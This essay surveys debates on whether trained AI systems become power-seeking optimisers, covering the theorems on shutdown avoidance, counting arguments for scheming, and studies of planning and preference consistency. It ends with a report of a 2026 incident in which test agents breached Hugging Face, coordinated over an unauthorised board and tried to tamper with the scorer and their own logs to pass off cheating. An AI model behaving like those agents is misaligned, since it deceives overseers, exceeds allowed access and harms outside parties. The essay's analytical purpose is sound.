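Omohundro and Bostrom argued only informally that agents with very different goals would seek resources and try to stay in operation. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, set out to prove a similar claim. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It describes a model of an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another, and a reward function gives every state a number. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. If the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward counts, all that matters is where it ends up.

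Suppose such an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, in which its operators have switched it off. The right branch leads to a choice among three end states in which it is still running. If the four rewards are independent random draws from the same range, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Turning right is therefore optimal for three quarters of reward functions, even though none of them was designed to favour survival.

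The theorem counts arrangements of rewards, so it doesn't need random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The 10 is on the left in 6 of these arrangements and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, at least as many arrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

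They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging the reward an agent could get from a given state over many reward functions, assuming it acts optimally for each. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. The three-way choice has a power of 3/4, because the agent can pick the highest of three rewards, which averages 3/4. Turning right therefore seeks power in this sense, and it is also optimal for most reward functions.

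One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man. Walking into a ghost leaves only the "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any resemble the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

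### What the theorem assumes

The agent in the theorem acts perfectly in a finite world that it can observe completely, which no real system does. "Most" also means most arrangements of the rewards, counted equally, whereas designers try to pick a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

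The result also depends on how one describes the outcomes. If the agent can choose which of three warning lights stays on after it shuts down, and the reward can differ from light to light, the left branch also has three end states and the right branch loses its advantage. If a chatbot's state is the full text of a conversation that never ends, every reply of a given length leaves equally many possible continuations, so the theorem doesn't favour any of them. Whether the theorem applies to a real machine depends on which differences between outcomes are relevant to the machine's goal, which the theorem cannot determine.

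*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. Its theorem requires only that the agent's decisions be *retargetable*, meaning that a change in some input, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, a machine with a dial numbered 1 to 6 might turn left at 1 and right at every other number. It maximises nothing, but five of its six settings send it to the right. If each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes can be converted into *n* different settings that lead to the larger set, and no two settings convert to the same one, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set. At the fork, swapping the best reward on the left with each of the three on the right gives *n* = 3. The theorem doesn't apply to a machine that always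 turns left, because that machine is not retargetable.

This version covers many decision procedures, including a quantiliser whose base distribution treats all plans alike. But it also covers a machine that picks one of the four end states at random and so stays switched on three times in four. If that counts as a tendency to seek power, it has little to do with how skilled the machine is.

Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, to show how a training method's skill matters. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for items elsewhere could get it out. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can find its way around, and changing the rewards can send it after different items. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more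 retargetable, because a useful method has to work for many tasks. On this view, the agents of 2022 were safe only because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions that resisting shutdown would require.

Turner himself became one of the main critics of applying these results to trained systems. He came to see optimal policies as a misleading focus for AI safety. He delayed publicising the second paper, partly because he feared it would reinforce misguided worries about utility maximisation, and by 2024 he was half-jokingly calling both papers irrelevant counting arguments. He still thought they were informative about a system that chooses according to outcomes it cares about. He objected that the reward function in the first paper serves as the agent's goal, because he no longer believed that rewards play that role in training.

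### Reward as a training signal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) points out that in the common version of reinforcement learning, the reward is a number in the update formula that determines how much more or less likely an action becomes. The network need not represent that number, let alone value it.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever calculations led to that action, which are probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot cares about clearing rubbish and later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would change it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor. Turner compares this to people who know that a drug would feel extremely good but avoid it because of what it would do to them.

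Training selects for reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as the colour red in the mazes where every door was red. It therefore may not produce networks that pursue reward. Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms end up with an optimal policy, but they assume that the agent tries everything often enough, and a robot that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

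This is a strong objection to inferring a network's goal from its reward function. If it is right, a flawed reward function doesn't automatically produce a machine that exploits the flaw as far as it can. Turner used to accept the textbook view himself, and he suggests that the word "reward" is part of the problem because it makes people think of something desirable.

The essay's claim, however, is narrower than its title suggests. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without a model of the environment. He also accepts that AIXI, an idealised agent that searches all possible plans for the most reward, would maximise its reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern Branwen's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models raise a further difficulty, which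 Turner said he hadn't analysed. The text they are trained on before reinforcement learning includes descriptions of it, so a model might think about its own reward from the start, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen those thoughts.

Even if Turner is right, the robot could be dangerous, because an AI with no interest in reward might still seek power. In a footnote to the essay, Pope remarks that such an AI would probably want control over the button, to prevent anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

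### Shards and simulators

In 2022, Turner and Pope proposed *shard theory* to explain what a trained network pursues if it doesn't pursue its reward. According to this theory, reinforcement builds up many separate influences on behaviour, called shards, each of which becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. A person might have one shard for sweet drinks, which is strong in a kitchen, and another for the company of friends, which is strong on a Friday evening. The theory treats a person's values as these shards acting together.

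An agent of this kind has no single quantity to maximise. The argument that extreme optimisation ruins whatever a target omits would then need a further step showing that the shards eventually merge into one target or that one of them takes over. That might happen, since a capable agent that reflects on its conflicting aims could find it useful to settle on fixed priorities. But those priorities might be a compromise that protects several values, as most people's are. Shard theory therefore makes the classic argument less certain without refuting it. The theory began as an account of human values, and its extension to artificial networks rests largely on analogy.

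Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that GPT, as it comes out of training on text, doesn't seem to pursue any goal across all its uses, though a suitable prompt can make it behave as if it had one. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which determine how a person moves and how a rock falls but have no goals themselves. Similarly, a language model can continue a fanatic's speech or a description of a pebble, and the fanatic's goals belong to the character rather than to the model. The essay calls the model a *simulator* and the things it generates *simulacra*.

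*Janus Simulators*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how writers in the 2010s sorted future AIs into three types: agents that pursue a goal by themselves, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. These writers argued at length about which type would be safest. Janus thought the first AIs interesting enough to test these arguments belonged to none of the types.

The simulator view is a good description of a model trained only to predict text. It helps explain why such a model can sound like a ruthless planner in one conversation and a kindly doctor in the next. The view is less reassuring about systems that can act, because a model simulating a fanatic could send real emails whether or not it had the fanatic's goals itself. It also fits later products less well, because developers now train the text predictor further to play one particular character and to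 succeed at tasks. Reinforcement learning on tasks rewards results, so accurate imitation matters only as far as it helps achieve them.

### Counting the possible goals

The worst case for developers is an AI that *schemes*, meaning that it behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith's report on scheming set out a counting argument. A network that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims needs fairly specific goals, but almost any long-term goal can give a capable network a reason to behave well for the time being. Among the possible networks that do well in training, there are therefore many more schemers than networks that share their developers' aims, and other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith put more trust in a looser version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming only make it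 a possibility worth taking seriously.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A network *overfits* when it gives the right answers to the examples it learned from and useless answers to anything new. Only specific functions give good answers to new questions, while an overfitted network can answer them in any way. Many more functions therefore overfit than don't, and by the parody's reasoning one should expect training to find one that does.

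They apply this to an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right sums for those 992 pairs, and nearly all of them fail on the rest. Yet the network learned to add pairs it had never seen. Networks that fit the training data but fail on new data do exist, and other researchers have produced them on purpose by rewarding failure on new examples. In one case, ordinary training produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time on new data. Deliberately spoiled networks close to it fitted the training data almost perfectly but were right less than 53% of the time on new data, where guessing would score 50%.

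Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The rule gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. A die has six faces, so each gets a probability of one sixth. But a falling die can have any orientation, and if all orientations were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner. The warning lights at the fork cause the same problem for Turner's theorem. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

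Defenders reply that the argument should count settings of a network's parameters rather than functions. Many different settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings that produce them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trillion settings produce correct addition, while each of a million strange functions comes from only ten settings. A randomly chosen setting that fits the examples is then 100,000 times more likely to add correctly than to compute any of the strange functions. Counted this way, the argument predicts that networks generalise, as they do.

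A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* then tries to rebuild the case for expecting scheming. The commenter argues that once a network can plan far ahead and understands that it is being trained, nearly every goal leads to good behaviour in training. Those goals therefore can't be distinguished by training performance, and most of them are unintended. The commenter concedes that deception takes extra computation, because the network has to keep track of both the truth and the false account it gives, and that this counts against scheming to some degree.

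The reply preserves the form of the argument but leaves it without a numerical probability of scheming. Calculating one would require knowing what share of the parameter settings that training might reach contain a schemer. Turner made this point in 2024, and Hubinger, who defends a version of the counting argument, agreed that nobody understands the space of settings well enough. Another commenter makes the same point with a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000. Almost every number between 0 and 1 is a wrong guess at the coin's bias, yet someone who guesses about 0.6 will be nearly right, because the evidence makes values near 0.6 much more likely than others.

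Counting does show that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about a network's goal when many goals would have produced it, so Belrose and Pope's title is too strong. Their estimate of 0.1% also has no firmer basis than the argument they criticise, because showing that an argument for expecting an outcome is bad doesn't show that the outcome is improbable. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states the general form of the argument with the condition "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. Most of the disagreement is about whether ordinary training provides such a reason.

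### Training for success on long tasks

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume that networks maximise their reward. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, summarises the book's central thesis as the claim that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from human ones and, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

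The first half of the case concerns how a network might come to steer strongly at all. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when developers train a system until it succeeds at hard tasks, they strengthen whatever keeps it on course when something goes wrong. An invented example shows how much the length of a task matters. Two versions of a system differ only in how often they get past each obstacle:

| Chance of getting past one obstacle | Success with 10 obstacles | Success with 50 obstacles |
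|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

The more persistent version succeeds between two and three times as often on the shorter task and over a hundred times as often on the longer one, so training on long tasks favours it far more heavily. This reasoning doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, tenacity is a feature of the behaviour that wins, and a system can have it without feeling any desire to win. A system made of shards could have it, and so could one that runs an explicit search.

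The second half concerns what the system steers towards. The book's online supplement says an AI would pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training." This is a counting argument, and the objections to counting arguments apply to it. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites a network trained on a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to run to the right and ignored the coin if someone moved it. When researchers put the coin in random places in about 2% of the training games, the network learned to go for the coin. It could in principle have learned a bizarre rule that fitted those few games, but it learned the simple one that the researchers wanted.

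Sceptics also doubt that strong search inside a system would lead to cunning behaviour. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital that plans operations with two programs. A language model suggests plans, and a second network, trained on past cases, picks the one it rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. They argue that if the system chose among more and more plans, pursuing this inner objective would produce nonsense rather than attempts to blackmail the management. The system would find plans that the second network happens to overrate, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never to operate.

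That is a fair description of a search scored by a fixed network, and it agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for reward models. But it doesn't easily apply to systems that developers train on real results. If the hospital rewarded the system only when patients recovered and nobody sued, the cleaning plan would fail and training would discourage it. A plan to hide a mistake from the patient's family might still earn the reward. As the reward follows real outcomes more closely, a system gains less from nonsensical plans and can gain more from plans that work in ways its developers would hate.

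The argument for persistence is the more convincing half of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. It is much less clear that a system that learns to get round closed roads and broken software will treat an operator who wants to stop it as one more obstacle. Developers can train the system on such cases and reward it for stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this to teach it to stop when stopping earns the reward, which may not cover a situation in which operators could no longer stop it. No training run can safely include that situation, so the example of the coin doesn't settle the question.

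This is partly why *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects to the book, which it says offers an extended metaphor instead of clear premises, and no theory that data could prove wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. But we can trust the prediction about ice because physicists have tested the theory of melting many times, and nobody has a comparable theory of what networks learn to pursue.

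### The precedent of evolution

Much of the book's evidence for alien preferences comes from the example of natural selection, which selected human ancestors for inclusive fitness alone, yet people now use contraception.

Turner relies on the same case in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that selection for fitness didn't produce creatures that aim at fitness, so selection for reward need not produce machines that aim at reward. Yudkowsky agrees, but he and Soares expect a powerful AI's aims to differ so badly from its developers' wishes that nobody survives. Turner thinks developers can use rewards to build up the aims they want, in the way that rewards for clearing rubbish build up an interest in clearing it.

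Pope had already objected that brains learn within a lifetime while evolution adjusts only the genes. In 2023 he applied this to the taste for ice cream, a standard example of a human aim that has diverged from fitness. People who like ice cream grew up with it, and their brains' reward circuits responded when they ate it. Their brains were not trained in the Stone Age and then moved to a modern city. For Pope, the nearest parallel in AI is a second training run in which developers reward a system for eating ice cream and it comes to like ice cream, which they could avoid by not giving the reward.

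Pope is right about ice cream, and his objection counts against the idea that an AI would behave perfectly until release and then reveal strange tastes. The objection is less reassuring if developers can't see what they are rewarding. People's innate reward circuits are a proxy for fitness, and evolution could not revise them in time when sugar became cheap. An AI that kept learning after its release, in surroundings its developers hadn't foreseen, would be in much the same position as people with easy access to sugar. But developers can at least inspect a system and change its rewards within days, while evolution needs generations.

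A related objection is that natural selection could not have attached a desire to inclusive fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. It produced desires for sugar and sex, and affection for children, instead. A language model has a concept of what people mean by helpfulness before reinforcement learning begins, so training might attach a desire to that concept directly. Yudkowsky's side can answer that biologists today understand fitness and still use contraception. This shows that learning what a process selected for doesn't make people want it, but it leaves open what would happen if selection acted on minds that already had the concept, which is the situation developers are in.

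Belrose and Pope go further and question whether networks have precise goals that training could get wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could never produce frogs that aim at flies specifically, because frogs that aim at small black dots would catch just as many flies. Fodor saw this as a problem for Darwinism, but Belrose and Pope take it as a reason to stop looking for precise goals inside frogs or networks. They treat talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour, and hold that a system has the right goal in every sense that matters if it acts correctly in all the situations it is likely to meet.

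The argument then depends almost entirely on what counts as "likely". Whether a frog snaps at dots or at flies matters a great deal to the frog if somebody flicks black pellets past it. Such pellets were absent from the situations that shaped the frog's behaviour, just as contraception was absent from those that shaped human desires. A superintelligence would create situations that nobody had met before, so its developers would have to know how it would behave in them, whether or not they call this knowledge of its goals.

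Evolution is good evidence that selection can produce strong optimisers with aims of their own. But it is a single case, so it does not show how often this happens under different methods. Selecting genes also differs so much from training networks that neither side can infer much from evolution about how harmful those aims would be.

### Why each side finds the other strange

In late 2025 Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies AI designs that resemble the brain, suggested why people on the two sides find each other's intuitions alien. He thinks human brains contain an innate reward for approval, which works even when nobody is watching. People feel proud of a plan that those they admire would praise, and uneasy about one they would have to hide. As a result, most people find it natural to be helpful, follow norms and let their goals change over time. Someone who treats everyone as a resource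 strikes them as rare and disturbing.

Theorists who expect disaster usually reason about agents that have no such reward. Such agents value honesty and cooperation only when these serve their goals, and it makes sense for them to protect those goals from change. Ordinary readers think this describes a psychopath and wonder why anyone would expect a machine to be one, while the theorists don't see why readers expect a machine to share a peculiarity of the human brain.

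Byrnes's account fits both reactions. On this account, the two sides disagree less about logic than about which kind of mind training will produce. Language models don't clearly support either side, because they learn from text by people who care about approval. They may acquire something that works like the human desire for approval, or they may only reproduce how people with that desire write.

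### Where the sides part

Turner, Pope and Yudkowsky all reject the idea that a network simply adopts its training objective as its goal. They make different predictions about the following questions:

- When several goals fit the training data, does training usually produce the simple one that developers had in mind, as it did once researchers moved the coin, and does this still hold for networks that know they are in training?
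- Does practice on long tasks produce one persistent aim that carries over to new situations, or many habits that apply only in situations like those in which they formed?
- Does a system that has learned to overcome ordinary obstacles also resist people who try to correct it or switch it off, and can training reliably prevent this?
- Do networks that understand reinforcement learning start to act for the sake of the reward?
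- How much of the human character that a model picks up from text remains after developers have trained it heavily for results?

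## 2022 to 2026: Evidence on whether AI systems are strong optimisers

Researchers have collected evidence on parts of the questions that divide the two sides, but nobody has settled those questions. Some have looked inside networks for signs of planning, and others have tested whether models make more consistent choices as they improve. In August 2026, outside investigators reported on a case in which AI agents went far beyond their instructions.

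### Look-ahead in a chess network

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an optimiser has to search internally, so some researchers have looked for search inside trained networks. Chess suits this work because people already know what searching in chess involves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They removed the hand-written search that the program normally combines with the network, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network itself. Given a position, the network gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, and it still plays well enough for a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

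Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles in which only one move wins. They dropped the puzzles that a weaker network could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough for those, and the ones that Leela, the network they were studying, got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. They tested whether Leela's choice of the knight move depends on the later rook move.

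The researchers used a method called *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which its top move was different, then copied some of the internal numbers from the second run into the first to see how the output changed. Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could do this one square at a time. Replacing the numbers for the square where the later move would land lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. They then excluded this square, the first move's landing square and the altered square. Replacing the numbers for the most influential of the other 61 lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which turns 50% into about 37%.

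They also blocked the parts of the network that seem to work out what the later move would achieve. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a 50% probability to 18%. Finally, they trained a simple program to read the later move from Leela's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same method on a network with random parameters.

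This is good evidence that Leela uses a future move to choose its current one, at least on hard puzzles that it solves. It does not show that Leela searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Their selection of puzzles also favoured sacrifices, and the results were weaker on puzzles without an immediate recapture on the same square. Chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, and Leela's developers had trained this network to imitate the results of an earlier version's hand-written search.

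Jenner and colleagues did not find an explicit objective either. The network's developers trained it to produce a second output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The experiments did not test whether the network chooses moves by comparing such estimates.

Cruz (2025) went further in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, though how far it looked ahead varied greatly between positions. He also found evidence that Leela considers several lines of play. This is closer to search, but Leela could consider alternatives without ranking them by an explicit score.

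Even when a network looks ahead, something else may determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela seems to find and then lose. It concludes that the look-ahead works normally on these puzzles, but that learned priors, or expectations about which moves tend to be good, override it. For instance, a network might work out that a queen sacrifice wins and still reject it because giving up the queen is nearly always a mistake. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed that it controlled the network would then predict the wrong move.

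### Plans in Sokoban and in verse

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto goal squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The paper found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance and helps cause them. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. During those steps the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute before it makes a push it can't undo. Nobody programmed this behaviour, but training rewarded it.

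Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some of the network's internal numbers represent a direction of travel at each square in the maze. A high number means the network will push a box in that direction if the box reaches that square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal squares, and puts negative values where obstacles block the way. It does this using a partial model it has learned of how each push changes a box's position.

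This comes closer to Hubinger and colleagues' picture than the first results on Leela did, because the researchers can describe how the network builds its plan. The goal squares and the negative values also partly serve as an objective. But the goal squares are part of the puzzle and change with every level, so they are not an objective of the network's own that it would carry into another task.

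Anthropic reported a simpler kind of planning in a language model in 2025. When the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it activated an internal representation of the word "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote a line that ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A system trained to predict one word at a time can therefore select the last word of a line before it writes the rest. The researchers did not find a score by which the model ranked whole lines.

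These results show that ordinary training can produce more than reflexes. People who expect learned optimisers can fairly say that networks learn to plan when planning helps, even if nobody designed them to. Sceptics can reply that every plan found so far serves a task that someone gave the network, such as winning a game or finishing a couplet. The argument about danger depends on an objective that persists across tasks, and none of these studies has found one. The studies also concern small networks or short stretches of text, so they show little about what happens inside a large model during days of work.

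### Consistent preferences

Researchers can also study a model's objectives by asking it to choose between outcomes and checking whether its choices are consistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no single ranking can describe its preferences. When a single ranking does fit its choices, researchers can at least treat the model as if it were trying to bring about the highest-ranked outcome.

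Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two events it would prefer and made it answer "A" or "B". They asked many times and swapped the order of the options, to reduce the effect of a habit such as always choosing A. They then gave each event an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering, and chose the values that best fitted the model's answers according to

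P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a number. If two events have average utilities of 2 and 1, for example, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the first about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. If a model chose at random in every comparison, a quarter of all triples of events would form a cycle like the one above. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle fell below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. In 20 invented scenarios, they tended to value a situation by how likely it was to lead to outcomes they preferred. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

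Some of the results bear on instrumental convergence. Larger models were less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had changed, which fits the prediction that agents will protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that present models actively resist such changes. Larger models were also more opposed to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion. Models moderately favoured other kinds of power, regardless of size.

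All of this concerns what models say they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, though the models were still only answering questions. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings, but the fitted ranking failed to predict a large minority of answers.

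*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether the rankings affect what models do. It first repeats the earlier result with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. Rankings fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. The paper then uses these rankings in experiments on behaviour and concludes that a gap exists between the rankings and what models do. For example, a model might reliably rank saving dolphins above saving sharks without working harder at a task when dolphins would benefit.

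A ranking can also be consistent when the amounts behind it are not. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to quantify a person's preferences. If a model estimates that someone would pay £30 for a kettle and £20 for a toaster, it should also estimate that they would pay £10 to swap the toaster for the kettle. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' estimates. The models were estimating what another person wanted, so this doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But a system that ranks options consistently may still not have consistent estimates of how much better one option is than another, which it would need to choose well between gambles.

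The consistency of the rankings is now well supported, but its cause is less clear. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences also become more alike as models get larger, and they suspect this happens because developers train the models on similar text. A larger model may simply have learned more precisely which answers a well-informed, polite assistant would give. Preferences learned this way could still matter, since people also pick up values from those around them. The argument about strong optimisers depends on whether a system acts on its ranking when nobody is asking it to choose, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

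### Systematic and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence from the opposite direction, by studying how models fail. A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same way. One that merely loses its way should go wrong differently each time. Hägele and colleagues separate these kinds of failure with a formula from statistics:

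error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 when a model always fails in the same way and 1 when its failures have nothing in common.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 20, and four models each answer it four times:

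| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 24, 24, 24 | 24 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 16, 24, 16, 24 | 20 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 21, 25, 21, 25 | 23 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 20, 22, 20, 22 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The last model is much better than the third and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen even faster than its variance. Random error can therefore make up a larger share of total error even as the amount of random error falls.

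Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, and used versions of the formula suited to multiple-choice answers and software tests.

The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Because this might only reflect that harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. The longer answers were about as accurate on average, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, improved the results and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet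 4, perhaps because the model had more chances to find and correct its mistakes.

**Size and difficulty.** In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also more systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser stepping towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily. However, the networks practised only on single steps from flawless examples, so they had no training in recovering from their own mistakes.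 Developers who reward a system for finishing long tasks do put pressure on it to recover, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress.

Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers. If single answers have a variance of 16, the average of 32 has a variance of 0.5. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually can't undo the action and try again.

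Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought the training objective was not seriously mistaken. They acknowledge that errors from a badly specified objective could come to dominate as models improve, since greater skill would reduce other kinds of error but not this one.

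The measure can also classify purposeful behaviour as random. Suppose an agent does a job honestly in nine attempts out of ten and cheats with great skill in the tenth, and evaluators score honest work as 1 and cheating as 0. The average is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. The formula counts 90% of the error as chance, even though the agent may have pursued one aim steadily while it cheated. Variance across attempts doesn't measure how determined the agent is within a single attempt.

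*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are therefore compatible. A model can rank 500 events consistently and still make unpredictable mistakes in a long calculation. Those who expect strong optimisers can point out that preferences have steadily become more consistent and that total error has fallen. Those who doubt it can point out that these preferences are weakly connected to behaviour, and that models were least steady on long tasks, which a dangerous plan would depend on. The models that Hägele and colleagues tested came out in 2025, though, and newer ones can work for much longer.

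### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators study the agents' behaviour, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 records of single agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

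OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Under the instructions, any other method would count as failure. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found and used a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of these took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

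Within hours, the agents on the board had found a way to work out the secret string for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they got the string. So they spent days trying to make cheating look legitimate, including by trying to interfere with the scorer and with the records of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Finding ready-made answers mattered less to them, since many agents were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution.

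About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal OpenAI model that the investigators call "highly persistent". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as a research prototype not intended for release. Nearly all the other agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. The incident is therefore evidence about what a company's most persistent systems can do under test, but only weak evidence about products in ordinary use.

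### One objective, many, or a faulty test

A single strong objective, getting a passing score, explains much of this, including how long the agents kept going and how often they changed their methods. One agent, which directed much of the research into cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had to break into. When other agents found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in the attack. Another agent considered an experiment that would have helped the group, but withdrew after estimating a benefit of under 5% and a risk to its own task of perhaps more than 20%. Both agents seem to have chosen their actions as means to an end.

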